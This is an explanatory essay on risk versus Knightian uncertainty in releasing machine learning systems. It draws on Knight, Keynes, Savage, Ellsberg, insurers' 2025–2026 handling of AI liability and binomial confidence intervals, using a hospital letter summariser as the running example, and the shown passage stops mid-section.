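# Risk and uncertainty in deploying machine learning systems: known error rates and unplanned uses by other people

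## What risk and uncertainty mean

Deploying a machine learning system means letting people use it, whether they are the staff of one hospital or anyone with an internet connection. Such systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so developers cannot find their failures by reading the code and have to test for them. The usual test runs the system on a set of cases and compares each output with the right answer. This gives an error rate, which is the share of cases from a stated source in which the system's output is wrong.

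A developer deciding whether to release a system needs more than that count. People and organisations outside the developer's control ("other actors") will use the system, adapt it, attack it and respond to it. Some of what they do will be unplanned use, meaning use that the developer neither designed nor tested for. Economists and philosophers have studied the different ways of not knowing what will happen for a century, and their vocabulary applies quite well to deployment, although machine learning researchers use some of the same words to mean something else.

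To see the difference between risk and uncertainty, suppose a developer offers a system that summarises hospital doctors' letters about their patients' diagnosis and treatment. The developer tests it on 3,000 letters and finds 6 serious errors. After the system is released, outsiders start using it to produce convincing false medical letters. They type in made-up details, and the system turns them into fluent text without making any errors.

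### Knight's three situations

The standard distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) by the American economist Frank Knight, who needed it to explain why profit exists. He argued that if everyone in a competitive market could foresee the future, producers would bid up the price of labour and materials until it equalled the product's selling price, leaving no profit. Chance alone does not change this. Some bottles always burst when champagne is made, but the producer loses a nearly constant share of them and adds the loss to the price, as with wages. To do this, the producer must know all the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Knight stated both requirements in one sentence but focused almost entirely on the probabilities.

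In games of chance, probabilities follow from symmetry. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that the chance of rolling a six is one in six, and Knight thought it ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. He called this a priori probability and held that it practically never occurs in business.

Unlike the odds of a die roll, the share of buildings in a region that will burn down in a year cannot be worked out from first principles, so someone has to keep records and count. The result, called a statistical probability, depends on a decision about which cases belong together, and that decision can be wrong. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This is weak evidence about how healthy the Philippines was, because the general population includes people of ages and occupations with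 very different death rates. Statisticians now use the term "reference class" for the group of past cases that provides a probability for the next one. The 3,000 hospital letters form a reference class, and the count of 6 errors gives a statistical probability.

Knight's remaining situation is that of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. He measures what he can, "figures" on the rest and arrives at an estimate. He can't work out the chance that the estimate is wrong from symmetry, and records of other people's factory extensions are little use because his circumstances are nearly unique. People still produce a number in such cases. The manufacturer judges how the extension will turn out, then judges how far to trust that judgment, and expresses his confidence as a fraction, such as nine chances in ten. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to read such a fraction as an objective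 probability.

In his next chapter, Knight defined the two terms. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group, by calculation or from records, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, generally because nobody can form the group. Insurance shows the practical difference. One owner can't tell whether his building will burn, but an insurer that covers enough buildings can predict fairly closely how many will, so each owner can pay a fixed premium instead of facing possible ruin. Life insurance comes closest to the ideal, because age, occupation and a medical examination sort people into groups with almost equal chances. Fire insurers had defined thousands of classes of building and still needed a good deal of judgment, while the manufacturer can't buy any insurance against his own bad decision.

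Knight recognised that some uncertainties can be insured, as risks can. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure against a coronation not taking place on schedule, or against the weather in a place with no weather records. If they judged competently and conservatively, their premiums covered their losses, because good and bad guesses cancel out over enough unrelated ventures. So the uniqueness of business decisions was not enough to explain why they go uninsured, and Knight gave two further reasons. First, the cancelling appears only after the fact, and a working life is too short for it to support much prediction. Second, insurance against one's own mistakes weakens the motive to avoid them (moral hazard), and an insurer cannot inspect the decision-maker's thinking.

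Knight made two other concessions that people who borrow the distinction tend to leave out. First, he granted that statistics and estimates differ only in degree. Nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone who accepts a loose enough standard of similarity can find some past factory extensions and count the successes. Some economists reject the distinction altogether. Second, he held that when a person faces one isolated case, it makes no difference to how they act whether the nine chances in ten come from records or from a hunch. The difference matters once cases come in groups. The owner of a summariser that handles letters every day is roughly in the position of the champagne producer, while the decision to release it looks more like the factory extension.

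### Keynes and probabilities without numbers

The British economist John Maynard Keynes reached a related conclusion in the same year. His *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) treats a probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion, namely the degree of belief in the conclusion that the evidence makes rational. This relation need not have a numerical value. Keynes also denied that one can always rank two probabilities. Suppose someone is about to go for a walk, and the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes was prepared to argue that sometimes rain is neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that the walker may then decide arbitrarily whether to take an umbrella.

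He pictured impossibility and certainty as two points with many paths running between them. Of two probabilities on the same path, the one nearer certainty is greater, but probabilities on separate paths may not be comparable. Only one path has numerical values, though paths can cross, so a probability with no number of its own may still be smaller than some numerical one. A developer may therefore have good grounds for saying that a probability is less than one in ten, but no grounds for any particular figure below that.

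Keynes also looked at Lloyd's, and he was less impressed than Knight was. In August 1912, underwriters there quoted premiums of 60 per cent of the sum insured for cover against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency, 30 per cent for Taft and 20 per cent for Roosevelt. A broker who sold 100 of cover on each candidate would collect 110 in premiums and pay out 100 whoever won, so the business could make money even if none of the rates measured a candidate's chances. An expert's willingness to name a figure, or even to bet on it, is therefore weak evidence that the figure has a basis.

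*A Treatise on Probability* takes a subtler example from a court case. A woman came top of her district in a newspaper beauty contest, but the organisers did not give her a fair opportunity to attend the final selection, where one man was to choose 12 winners from 50. The Court of Appeal allowed the jury to put a value on her lost chance. Based on averages, that chance was 12 in 50, but Keynes pointed out that this number ignores part of the evidence, including the man's taste and her success in the district. People ignore evidence in much the same way when they pick a convenient reference class to put a number on an awkward case.

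Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, listed matters for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability: the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote, in the line people usually quote from him on this subject. He added that people must act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation.

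### Outcomes missing from the list

Keynes could name the possible outcomes in his examples, such as war or no war and the different prices copper might fetch, but he didn't know their probabilities. A person may also not know all the possible outcomes, and later economists treated this as a separate condition. The survey *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) sorts economic models by what the people in them know. Under risk, they know the possible states of the world and the probabilities. Under ambiguity, they know only the states. Under unawareness, they don't know all the states. A later survey, *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014), calls unawareness different in principle from lacking probabilities over a complete list of states. In models of unawareness, only the modeller knows the complete list, and the decision-maker works from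 part of it.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) discusses what philosophers call limited awareness. In the book's usage, a person is aware of a possibility if he or she could factor it into the decision as things stand, with no further evidence or reflection. A developer who would say "of course" on hearing about the false medical letters, but who would have needed an afternoon's thought to come up with the idea, was unaware of it when making the decision. Awareness growth occurs when someone comes to consider a new possibility. The book starts from a puzzle: people don't control which possibilities they are aware of at a given moment, and awareness growth surprises them, yet they do seem to learn in which situations to expect such surprises. The formal theory of awareness growth bears on how to choose between ways of releasing a system.

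Nobody can name a specific possibility they have failed to consider, because naming it would mean considering it. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* gives a version of this point from formal work on unawareness, that a decision-maker cannot be aware of their own unawareness. People can still suspect, sometimes with good reason, that they have missed something.

Knight gave only one sentence to outcomes that nobody foresees. After listing the ways in which people differ in handling uncertainty, he added, for completeness, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Later writers have nonetheless used the term "Knightian uncertainty" for both unforeseen outcomes and unknown probabilities. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, equate it roughly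 with "unknown unknowns", the things that people do not know they do not know. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, applies the term to uncertainty about which probability law governs the outcome. His example is a gambler facing ten doors, each of which leads to a roulette wheel with a different distribution. The gambler does not know which wheel he will play, but he does know that the ball will land in one of the pockets. If his awareness were limited, something could happen that he had not considered possible.

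Under Knightian uncertainty, a decision-maker may be able to list the possible outcomes but has no good basis for their probabilities. Under limited awareness, the list omits some outcomes that matter. A developer can at least ask how bad a listed outcome would be and prepare for it. When an outcome is missing, the list still looks complete because the probabilities of the listed outcomes add up to one. Adding an entry for "something else" reserves a little probability for missing outcomes, but it is hard to estimate the loss they would cause.

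The same false medical letters could fall under either heading, depending on what the developer's staff had foreseen. If someone on the staff had thought of forgery before release but could not say how many people would try it, the developer faced Knightian uncertainty. If nobody had thought of it, the developer had limited awareness.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers may well think first of machine learning's own pair of terms, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) define aleatoric, or data, uncertainty as the part that more data cannot remove, such as sensor noise or disagreement among the people who label the examples. Epistemic, or model, uncertainty is the part that more information reduces. For example, a network trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat will do badly on cats,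 and more pictures of cats will help.

One might match aleatoric uncertainty with Knight's risk and epistemic uncertainty with his uncertainty. The arithmetic shows why this does not work. A classifier gives each possible label a probability *p*, and a common measure of its uncertainty is the entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, with the sum running over the labels. For two labels, and logarithms to base 2, H goes from 0 when one label has all the probability to 1 bit when they have half each. To split this figure into its two parts, researchers often train several networks on the same task and compare them:

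- Suppose two networks process a blurred picture and both give cat and dog one half each. Each has an entropy of 1 bit and they agree, so the whole bit counts as aleatoric.
- Suppose instead that one network gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1. Each has an entropy of 0, but their average is again one half each, with an entropy of 1 bit. That bit comes entirely from the disagreement and counts as epistemic.

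Both calculations divide all the probability between the same two labels, cat and dog, even if someone feeds in a picture of a horse. Valdenegro-Toro calls this the closed set assumption, because the model works as if no other classes existed. More elaborate methods have the same limitation. Bayesian statistics updates the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in, but as Lehman and colleagues point out, someone must first define the space of hypotheses. Engineers therefore normally compute epistemic uncertainty within a fixed model, which makes it closer to what Knight called risk than its name suggests.

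The broad definition covers somewhat more. Valdenegro-Toro counts model misspecification, the gap between the model's equations and the process that produced the data, as epistemic uncertainty. He also describes methods that try to detect inputs unlike anything in the training set, but they work imperfectly. A network trained on handwritten digits gave very low uncertainty scores to some pictures of clothing.

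Better detection would not have caught the false medical letters. The outsiders typed in ordinary-looking clinical details of the kind the developer built the system to handle. A low uncertainty score would be correct, because aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both concern the chance that an output is wrong, and these letters match the details entered.

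## Deciding which questions can be given a probability

Before releasing the hospital summariser, its developer wants to know how often it will make serious errors and whether outsiders will use it to forge medical letters. Anyone following Knight would give the errors a probability and treat the forgery as uncertain. Many economists and statisticians disagree, and think the developer should also give forgery a probability and use it just like the error rate.

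### Probabilities from betting choices

They begin with how people act. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey objected that he could not perceive the logical relations on which Keynes had built his theory. He proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets that person would accept. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory. In his version, a person names a price for a ticket that pays £1 if some event happens, and must be willing to buy or sell at that price. The price is the person's probability for the event.

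Suppose a manager at the developer puts a value of 30p on a ticket that pays £1 if someone forges a letter within a year, and 60p on a ticket that pays £1 if nobody does. If she sells both to a colleague at those prices, she receives 90p and has to pay out £1 whatever happens. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1, and similar arguments give the other rules of probability. These arguments don't determine whether the forgery ticket should cost 30p or 3p. De Finetti accepted this because he did not believe there was a correct price.

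The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory a more general form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed that if someone's preferences between actions satisfy a short list of conditions, that person chooses as if they had given every state of the world a probability and every outcome a value, and then picked the action with the highest average value. An observer can find the manager's probability that someone will forge a letter by offering her a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if someone forges a letter, and the second if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers the forgery bet when 5 balls are red and the urn bet when 15 are, her probability lies between 5 and 15 per cent, and further choices narrow the range. The economist Milton Friedman concluded in *Price Theory* (1976) that Knight's distinction was not valid,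 and that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

Suppose releasing a system would bring a developer £150,000 and a wave of forgery would cost £2 million. If the developer cares about the average result, release is worthwhile only when the probability of forgery is below 7.5 per cent. Even a developer who declines to name a figure acts as if the probability were below that threshold by releasing the system, or above it by holding the system back.

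An argument that doesn't rely on bets is probably better. The online essay *Risk and uncertainty* rejects Knight's distinction, arguing that all real cases lie on a continuum between knowing the probabilities for certain and knowing nothing about them. Even a die can't be known for certain to be fair, since someone may have swapped it or it may have worn unevenly. With a new virus, anyone can say that it is more likely to kill fewer than a million people than more than a trillion. The essay also cites the philosopher Dominic Roser, who compares a policymaker who discards poorly grounded probabilities to a pilot with poor eyesight who decides to close her eyes.

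### Ellsberg's urn, small worlds and the wheel

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that Savage's theory cannot accommodate. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion nobody has disclosed. People choose twice, for the same prize each time:

- They can bet on red or bet on black. Most choose red.
- They can bet on "red or yellow" or bet on "black or yellow". Most choose "black or yellow".

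No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring red to black implies that P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first choice. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, which here are red (30 in 90) and "black or yellow" (60 in 90). Knight had written that a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to bet as though the chances were equal. Someone who reasoned that way about Ellsberg's urn would have no preference between the two bets in either pair.

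So Friedman's claim fails as a description of how people behave. Defenders of Savage answer that his theory says how people ought to choose, and that Ellsberg had found a common error. But people usually abandon an error once someone explains it, and Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing the conflict. *Risk and uncertainty*, again following Roser, replies more sharply that a rule of always avoiding unknown probabilities is too crude, since few people would insist on an urn with 1 per cent winning tickets over one with an unknown share. This doesn't show that each event has a single probability, though, because someone who thinks in ranges can prefer the known odds in Ellsberg's case and the unknown ones here.

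Savage also limited his own theory to "small worlds", where a person can list the states that matter and the consequence of each action in each state. His example was a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With two states and three actions, the cook can write out all six consequences. Savage thought it preposterous to push the method to its extreme, and considered even planning a picnic or playing chess to be beyond it. The states and consequences of releasing software to the public are much harder to list than those of a picnic.

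In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King give the best-known example of what lies outside a small world. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have given a probability to its invention, because anyone able to ask the question would already have thought of a wheel. De Finetti's method could not have been used either, since nobody could have described the event to write on the ticket. Another online essay, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, gives a more recent example. If someone had been asked two centuries ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023, they would have compared it with the other sciences they knew or could imagine, which very likely would not have included computer science.

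The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended Knight's distinction in 2024, with regulators in mind. He accepted that choices reveal subjective probabilities. But an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about traffic and strangers, he argued, and this does not show that the dogs never face uncertainty. He cited the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that one could get a political scientist to state the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would consider acting on the answer. Sunstein still thought that pure uncertainty was "pretty rare" in regulators' work, because they can usually put some bounds on a probability.

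The betting argument shows that a developer can always get a probability for an event that someone has described, but it gives no reason to trust that probability. The argument also doesn't apply to events that nobody has described.

### Fragile probabilities and ranges

Much of the dispute goes away if the difference between risk and uncertainty is one of degree, as Knight admitted. A developer can then state a probability and record how much evidence supports it.

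One test is how far new evidence would move the probability. If one coin has landed heads in about half of 10,000 tosses and another has never been tossed, most people would give heads a probability of one half for either coin. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability for the tested coin barely changes. For the other coin, someone who began by thinking every possible bias equally likely should use the formula (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which gives 11/12. The credence, or degree of belief, in heads was stable for the tested coin and fragile for the other, though both began at one half.

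The summariser made 6 serious errors in 3,000 letters, a rate of 0.2 per cent. If the next 100 letters contain 2 more errors, an unusually bad batch, the rate rises only to 0.26 per cent. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of forgery. A single advertisement for fake letters made with the system could raise that close to certainty. She can reasonably hold the 10 per cent estimate, but she should expect to revise it. An afternoon spent looking for such advertisements would probably teach her more than another 1,000 test letters.

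A credence can also be a range. De Finetti required people to buy and sell at the same price. Without that requirement, the manager can name the most she would pay for the forgery ticket, say 2p, and the least she would accept for selling one, say 40p. Her credence then runs from 2 to 40 per cent. Ranges can also explain how most people bet on Ellsberg's urn. The probability of red is exactly one third, and that of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. "Black or yellow" has a probability of exactly two thirds, and "red or yellow" could have any from one third to one. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability, which is only one of several rules for using ranges, will make the same choices as most people.

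Choosing a range also takes judgment, and the manager may find it as hard to defend 2 per cent as a lower limit as to defend any single figure. She has to rule out some opinions at the start, because a range that allows every possible opinion would include some that no amount of evidence could change, and so it would never narrow.

*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* suggests dividing the probability among yes, no, and the possibility that the question is the wrong one. The forecaster's model cannot supply the last figure, so the essay would base it on the kind of evidence behind the model, such as how long the forecaster has studied the subject and how many of their predictions have come true. One reader replied that forecasters should instead name the circumstances in which their model would fail. This is probably more useful to a developer, since staff can watch for those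 circumstances. Another reader objected that in very unfamiliar situations people may not foresee even generally how things could go wrong, and the reply does not fully answer this objection.

The three positions lead to different advice about the release worth £150,000 with a possible loss of £2 million:

- A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, would ask several informed people for the chance of forgery, take the average and use it. At 5 per cent the expected loss is £100,000, so the developer should release, then keep the forecasts and score them later.
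- A follower of Knight would point out that 5 per cent and 10 per cent lead to opposite decisions and that nobody on the staff can tell them apart. The developer should stop refining the figure and change the release so that forgery would do less damage or come to light sooner.
- Someone who uses ranges would write down "2 to 40 per cent, fragile" and compare it with the break-even point of 7.5 per cent. The range includes the break-even point, so the evidence does not settle the decision.

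If forgery would cost only £250,000, the break-even point would be 60 per cent, above the whole range, and all three advisers would recommend release. A developer should therefore work out the break-even point before arguing about the probability, because quite often the argument will not change the decision.

### Four checks for sorting a question

To decide which questions can be given a probability, a developer can check whether the list of possible outcomes is complete, whether a relevant reference class exists, whether the process will stay the same, and whether anyone will change their behaviour because of the measurement.

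A summary either contains a serious error or does not, so once the hospital has defined "serious", the list of possible outcomes for the accuracy question is complete. The list "someone forges letters, or nobody does" is also complete, but only trivially. It misleads people because the release decision depends on everything that outsiders might do, and forgery is just one possibility that somebody happened to think of. The developer should check whether the list of harms other people could do with the system is complete, and nobody can confirm that it is.

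The 3,000 test letters can serve as the reference class for future letters if both sets come from the same departments and from doctors with similar habits. Forgery has several possible reference classes, and none is clearly the best. For example, the record of earlier medical summarisers might suggest a 2 per cent chance of serious forgery in the first year, that of letter-writing tools 15 per cent, and that of general chatbots 40 per cent. An honest report would give all three figures and name the class behind each.

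The developer can partly control stability. The hospital can keep using the version it tested and can notice when doctors adopt a new letter template. Anyone who updates the underlying model has to count errors again. The amount of forgery depends on factors the developer doesn't control, such as how good rival tools are and how carefully employers and pharmacies inspect letters.

The remaining check is whether people will react to the measured rate. Hospital letters stay the same whether or not someone has measured the error rate, but if the developer announces that its filter stopped 99 per cent of forgery attempts in tests, forgers will look for wording that gets through. Doctors fall somewhere in between. Some will stop reading the original letter once they are told that 499 summaries in 500 have no serious error. The error rate stays at 0.2 per cent, but each error then does more harm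 because fewer people catch it.

If a question passes all four checks, the developer can report a single figure with its margin of sampling error. If the reference class or the stability of the process is in doubt, the developer should report a range and list the events that would make it worthless. If people will react to the measurement, the developer should date the figure and plan to measure again. If the list is incomplete, the developer can still report figures for the listed items, but nobody should present their total as the risk of release.

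Plenty of questions fall between the two halves of the hospital example:

| Question | Where it is weak | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the summariser err at a second hospital? | Different departments and writing habits | The first hospital's rate under its own name, until someone samples the second |
| How many doctors still read the original letter? | They relax as their trust grows, and take more care when someone is watching | A dated figure from ordinary working days, with a date for the next count |
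| How many new customers will pay with stolen cards? | Thieves adapt, but payment firms have large and recent records | A rate, with frequent updates |
| Will the system fail on the day a new national letter format arrives? | No past cases | A range at most, and a trial run with letters in the new format |

Sorting questions by subject, with technical ones under risk and human ones under uncertainty, is a mistake, as the stolen cards show. Knight listed theft, burglary and embezzlement among the hazards that insurers already covered in 1921. A technical question can also lack any record, as with the new letter format.

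Another common mistake is to sort a question once and never revisit it. A question that had no usable reference class last year may have one now, because more records have accumulated. A change to the product can also mean that a good record is no longer a guide to the future. People also read "no incidents so far" as a probability of zero, when it may only mean that few people have used the system or that nobody was looking for incidents.

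The most damaging mistake is to leave a hazard out of the decision because nobody can give it a well-founded probability. *Risk and uncertainty* quotes a warning from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, two researchers on global catastrophes, that considering only the risks that can be studied rigorously would mean ignoring many of the largest. The opposite mistake is to call something unknowable when the staff have not counted it. A developer that has logs of what people typed but has never read them has not made the effort to find out, and cannot use Knight's idea of uncertainty as an excuse.

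### What insurers' treatment of AI shows

Insurers provide an outside check on this sorting because they lose money when they get it wrong. Knight thought an insurer had to predict its total losses and also persuade each customer that the premium was a fair share, which requires grouping similar cases fairly accurately. Sickness and accident insurance did this badly in his day because nobody could describe and classify the cases objectively, and he wrote that the policies "cost vastly more than they should". He also noted that fires spread, so losses tend to occur together.

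Late in 2025 several large American insurers, including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The same article reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims related to it would probably increase. Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* reports that AIG also said it had "no plans" to use its exclusions for the time being. Berkley's proposed exclusion covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The insurer could therefore invoke it if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved.

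Verisk, whose policy wording many American insurers use, has three standard exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The definition in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any trained system that can create text, so it would apply to the hospital summariser. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April press report that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests.

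An approved filing allows an insurer to use the exclusion forms but does not require it to. In July a Verisk executive who had helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). By November the trade press was describing exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

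Other insurers were selling AI cover in the same months, and CSIS lists several of the new policies. CFC wrote AI explicitly into seven of its product lines in June 2026, Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as inaccurate output, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. The most instructive product is from the German reinsurer Munich Re and has been on sale since 2018. Munich Re agrees an error rate or accuracy target with the customer for a particular use of a system, and pays if the system does worse. For the summariser, such a policy would cover the error rate, which passes the four checks, and would pay out if serious errors rose well above 0.2 per cent. It would pay nothing for the forged letters, because the system makes no errors in producing them.

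An insurer's decision to exclude a risk doesn't show that the risk is uncertain in Knight's sense. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) distinguishes two worries among insurers, the lack of reliable data on incidents and the fear of extremely large losses. The second has little to do with whether anyone knows the probability.

For example, suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and it will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. It can charge each customer $10,000 plus costs without much worry. Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once. Each customer's risk is unchanged, and the average annual loss is still $10 million, but the insurer now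 pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It may well refuse to insure them, even though it knows the probability exactly.

The insurer Chubb warns that a faulty AI system may repeat the same mistake across thousands of transactions or customers, and CSIS quotes an executive at the broker Aon who feared a single provider's mistake turning into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". AI companies themselves may also face losses too large to insure. Semafor reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million, far below its possible liabilities. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

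Part of the trouble is missing data. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that most answers rested on opinion and that insurers collected little information about how customers used AI. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re complained that the usual tests of AI models were not designed for underwriting (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Its head of cyber security told Reinsurance News, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". Insurance against cyberattacks also began with little data. According to the legal research group LawAI, most organisations kept attacks quiet and had no duty to report them, so insurers could not tell how often they happened. That market took about 20 years to mature, and large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 supplied much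 of its evidence.

Even with better records, some losses will be hard to predict. American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137 per cent between 2024 and 2025, so an insurer that used a perfect count for 2024 to predict the next year would have been badly wrong. The size of losses also varies widely. CSIS cites both an award of 812 Canadian dollars against Air Canada for its chatbot's false statements and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. EconoFact expects past data to be a weak guide to the most important future harms because the technology changes so fast. An essay in AI Frontiers proposes that the US government run an exercise to estimate losses from AI catastrophes without precedent. The exercise might well produce useful figures, but they would be what Knight called estimates.

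Some economists think Knight used "uncertainty" to mean cases where insurance fails because customers take less care once covered, or because the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. On their reading, a refusal to insure AI can be a sign of uncertainty even if everyone involved has a probability in mind. CSIS reports that insurers cannot see how customers run their systems, which makes both problems worse. But if uncertainty means the lack of well-grounded probabilities, a refusal is weak evidence of it. A sale is also weak evidence that such probabilities exist, because a cap of $25 million lets an insurer take on a chance it cannot measure, as Lloyd's underwriters did with the coronation. Insurers and their partners also have products to sell. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry dismissed an AIUC report's warnings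 of "largely unpriced" risks from AI agents as part of a campaign for new policies.

A developer can learn more by asking an insurer why it refused to quote than by counting refusals. The developer can ask whether the insurer would quote if it had a complete record of every relevant incident over the past three years. If it would, the problem is missing data, and the developer may be able to supply some. If it would still refuse because one failure could hit all its customers together, the probability may be well known. But if it says that three-year-old incidents are a poor guide to next year's, it has found the same weakness as the stability check. A complete record would probably be enough for the summariser's errors, but for the forged letters it would only describe what forgers did with the tools they had before this one.

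## Measuring an error rate and saying what it covers

The summariser's serious errors pass the four checks, so the developer can report a rate for them. Six errors in 3,000 letters is a rate of 0.2 per cent, but another 3,000 letters from the same hospital might easily have produced 3 errors or 10. Whoever decides whether to release the summariser needs to know how far the true rate could be from the measured rate, and which letters the measured rate covers.

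### From a count to a range

Suppose the system errs on each letter with the same unknown probability *p*, whatever happened on the other letters. The chance of exactly *k* errors in *n* letters is then

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).

Statisticians use this formula in reverse to find which values of *p* fit the count. If *p* were 0.07 per cent, a batch of 3,000 letters would contain 6 or more errors only about one time in forty. If *p* were 0.43 per cent, it would contain 6 or fewer about one time in forty. These two values are the ends of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The 95 per cent describes the method, which would capture the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time if used on many systems.

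If the hospital sends 100,000 letters a month through the summariser, it should expect about 200 serious errors a month, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 435. If it hires enough staff to deal with 200, it should also have some plan for 400.

Many textbooks give the shortcut *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here produces 0.04 to 0.36 per cent. It relies on a bell curve, which fits badly when there are only six errors, and the upper end, which is the one a cautious buyer cares about, comes out too low.

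The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many errors the testers have seen. With 60 errors in 30,000 letters, the rate is still 0.2 per cent, but the interval narrows to between 0.15 and 0.26 per cent. Measuring a good system precisely therefore takes many test cases, because its errors are rare.

### When the test finds no errors

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. The chance of getting through *n* letters without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run of 3,000 letters gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent, which still allows 100 serious errors a month at this hospital. (The rule puts the whole 5 per cent on one side. A two-sided interval has its upper end at about 3.7/*n*.)

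By the same rule, the developer needs 30,000 letters without an error to claim a rate below one in 10,000. A claim of one in a billion needs 3 billion letters, which would take this hospital 2,500 years. For the most critical systems on an airliner, regulators set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure to support that figure. If it did fail, the engineers would change the software and have to start the count again.

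Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that someone who knows only that a system has run for some period without failing can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. So after 3,000 clean letters, there would be roughly a 50% chance that the next 3,000 were clean too. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

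Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem in the other 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, but they found that this also needs excessive testing. The other is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in about 32,000 cases, and they fail independently, both will fail together only about once in a billion. Testers can check a failure rate of one in 32,000 in a reasonable time. But suppose the second program fails on one in a hundred of the cases that defeat the first. The joint failure rate is then about 300 times higher than it would be if the failures were independent, and only a huge test would reveal this.

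Aircraft engineers therefore also rely on evidence about how people designed and checked the code. Machine learning offers less of this evidence, because a learned component's behaviour comes from data instead of written instructions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, makes this point.

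### How the assumptions fail

The interval of 0.07 to 0.43 per cent allows only for chance in which letters the testers drew. It rests on the assumptions that the testers drew the letters independently from the same source as later letters, that the system stays fixed, and that somebody can reliably recognise an error.

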